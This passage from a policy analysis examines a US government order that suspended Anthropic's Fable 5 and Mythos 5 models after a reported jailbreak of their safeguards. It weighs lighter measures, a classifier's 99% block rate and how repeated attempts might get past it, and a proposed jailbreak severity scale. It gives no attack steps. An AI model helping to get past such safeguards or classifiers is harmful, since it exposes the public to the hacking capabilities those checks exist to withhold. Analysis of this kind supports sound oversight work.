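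These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had a commercial reason to want its model back. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had given her the report.

The two sides may also have been assessing different things. Anthropic compared what the technique had produced with what other models could produce, while officials seem to have worried about what else it might unlock. Fox Business describes a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, whereas Axios' sources spoke of "portions" of them. If the technique gave access only to what Kimi K2.7 could already do, the marginal risk was close to zero, because anyone abroad could download Kimi. But the comparison with Kimi would not capture the risk if the technique was the first sign of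 a wider vulnerability.

There may have been a second reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their conversations about the flaw and the export controls.

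Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the government doesn't appear to have published the Amazon report or its own assessment. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses models. He also said the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one.

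### No stated tolerance

Lutnick didn't say how much risk the government would accept when he imposed the order or when he withdrew it. The closest thing to a standard came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that other models weren't threats because they were less capable than Mythos. That capability threshold can't explain why the order was withdrawn, because Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model on 1 July as on 12 June.

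A court could try to infer the tolerance, T, from the government's two decisions, as WTO panels sometimes do. The risk under the old safeguards must have been above T, and the risk under the new arrangements must have been at or below it. If Anthropic is right that the flaw added almost nothing, the two risks were nearly equal, and T would have to lie in the small gap between them. It seems more likely that officials learned the first risk was lower than they had feared, or that they gave weight to something other than the flaw.

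The terms of the withdrawal support the second explanation. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company didn't keep these commitments. Reporting malicious activity plausibly makes Fable 5 safer. A promise about future models does much less to make Fable 5 safer, so a regulator under a restraint duty would struggle to justify making the model's return depend on it.

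Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft a scale that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take a user beyond existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn into an attack?
4. How easily can other people obtain it?

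The first question is about marginal risk, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon finding would score low. With a shared scale, the two sides could have argued about something specific on 12 June. The government would still have had to decide which score justifies taking a model away from its users.

### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

The order's terms would have let Americans keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking account holders' nationality wouldn't have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses build models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. A Canadian working for a company in Ohio might have used Fable 5 through one of these without having an Anthropic account.

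Anthropic had a few hours to comply and faced criminal penalties for mistakes, so a complete shutdown was the safest option. With a few weeks' notice, it could perhaps have kept serving some customers, such as defence contractors that already check their employees' nationality.

A regulator applying the requirement would have to measure how restrictive an order is by how much access people will actually lose. In this case, everyone who used Fable 5 lost access, and Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Feasibility usually comes up when a developer says it can't afford a milder safeguard, but here the government's narrower measure wasn't feasible, which left only the broader one.

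The nationality limit was also a poor fit for the risk. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, asks why vulnerabilities too dangerous for foreigners, including allies, would be acceptable in American hands. An American criminal could have used the same technique. The shutdown dealt with that problem, although the letter hadn't ordered one. Officials may well have expected a shutdown, since they had asked for one a few hours earlier. The order may have been limited to foreigners because export law gave officials power only over foreigners' access.

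### Which lighter measures existed?

The government and Anthropic had at least four less restrictive options, but not all of them were ready on 12 June.

| Lighter measure | Who would have kept access | Ready on 12 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt Anthropic's foreign staff | Employees, including people who could help fix the flaw | Yes, with a different sentence in the letter |
| Let vetted partners keep Mythos 5 | Organisations Anthropic had already approved | Probably, at least for American ones |
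| Send all security and coding requests to a weaker model | Everyone who used Fable 5 for other work | Unclear |
| Add a classifier aimed at the reported technique | Nearly everyone, with more wrongful blocks for programmers | No |

The first option is the easiest to defend. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June, and there is no public explanation of why he couldn't have done so two weeks earlier. Rozenshtein warned at the time that barring them might keep out some of the researchers needed to solve the problem.

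The Amazon report concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic's partners were using Mythos 5 because it had fewer safeguards. A flaw in Fable 5's filters is little evidence that a vetted power company will misuse a model it already has permission to use for security work. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the partner programme. The government may have needed time to check that list if it suspected Chinese access. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), it had already threatened export controls over one foreign organisation's access to Mythos, which Anthropic then revoked. Such suspicions are a reason to remove doubtful partners first and review the rest, but they don't obviously justify cutting off every partner for two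 weeks.

The third option was to widen Fable 5's existing fallback to Opus 4.8 to cover almost any request involving code. This would have taken the new model away from programmers while still letting lawyers, translators and patients use it. A crude block like this should be quicker to build than a precise one, perhaps taking hours or days, but neither side has published an estimate. The block would also have needed testing, because a technique that gets past one classifier might get past a wider one.

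Anthropic chose the fourth option, a classifier, which took most of the 18 days between the order and its withdrawal. The classifier was therefore not a reasonably available measure on 12 June, but once it worked, it was a reason to end the order.

### The 99% figure

By Anthropic's own figure, its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so if Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, the department's own testers thought the old safeguards were strong, although the order had treated them as inadequate.

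The figure covers one known technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier works against other techniques, or against an attacker who studies it and adapts. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on. A regulator would also want to know what happens when someone keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, since repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason and monitoring may catch the user. Anthropic also says that whatever gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

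Anthropic gives no figure for the burden on legitimate users either. It acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Those requests then go to Opus 4.8. If the flaw exposed no capability that other models lacked, programmers lost some access for almost no reduction in risk. That would be hard to justify for long under the restraint duty. Anthropic promised to make the classifier more precise.

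### The case for the order

The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they could know how serious the flaw was. Six companies had contacted them within a day, including one that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anthropic, Amazon and the government then took two weeks to review the evidence. If the bypass had turned out to be broad, two weeks of open access might have let attackers collect exploits that nobody could take back.

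Suspending a hosted model is also reversible. Users lost access for 18 days and then got it back, which is roughly how a provisional measure is supposed to work. The government may also have had classified evidence, for instance about Chinese access. A least-restrictive-measure requirement would need some way for a judge to examine such evidence privately, or any agency could defend any order by citing secret evidence.

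This defence is strong for the first few days and weaker after that. On 12 June, Anthropic was already claiming that other public models could produce the same results. Government testers could have checked this within days, because the government had the Amazon report and anybody could use the other models. Uncertainty about Fable 5 also doesn't explain why Anthropic's own engineers lost access, or why vetted partners waited until 26 June.

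### The case against it

The critics' most convincing objection is that the letter is "standardless", as Rozenshtein puts it. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted access for every foreign national. Harvard Law Review adds that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick questions that come close to the least-restrictive-measure test. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked what evidence the department had required and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would lead the department to lift the order. A regulator that had compared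 its options before acting could have answered most of these questions from its files.

More than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the order, in an open letter reported by SC Media. They wanted future restrictions used only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety, which is effectively a least-restrictive-measure requirement. They also argued that Mythos-class models weren't uniquely good at hacking. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, replied that some of the signatories had earlier presented the same abilities as a threat.

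Despite their dispute, Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants this done through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

No court decided who was right. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company dropped the case after access was restored, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. A restriction that lasts less than three weeks will often end before a judge can rule on it, so a right to sue may offer little protection against short orders unless courts hear such cases very quickly.

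Nobody knows whether the suspension order prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online. A statutory test might have led to the same shutdown with better documentation. The long quarrel between Anthropic and the administration also makes the case unusual, since officials might have treated another company differently. The case doesn't show how to restrict open weights, since the order worked only because Anthropic could switch the models off.

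### The request to OpenAI

The government used a lighter measure with OpenAI in the same month. After OpenAI showed officials its GPT-5.6 models, the officials asked the company to delay their public release. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI began its preview for government-approved customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the number of these customers at around 20.

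This restricted users less than the Fable 5 order in two ways. Some organisations could use GPT-5.6 from the start, and nobody's existing tools stopped working, because nobody had yet built the model into their work. The timing made this possible. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable 5 shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), whereas Fable 5 was already public when the Amazon report arrived.

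OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but a competitor had just lost its two best models in one evening. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. OpenAI also objected to the arrangement as a long-term default because it "keeps the best tools" from users and cyber defenders, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

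The government published no risk tolerance for the lighter measure either, and its decisions are hard to reconcile. On the same day, it cleared over 100 organisations to use Mythos 5, which it had considered dangerous enough for an emergency order, and about 20 to use GPT-5.6. Officials may have had good reasons, such as having had longer to study Mythos 5, but a consistency rule like Article 5.5 of the SPS Agreement would have required them to state those reasons.
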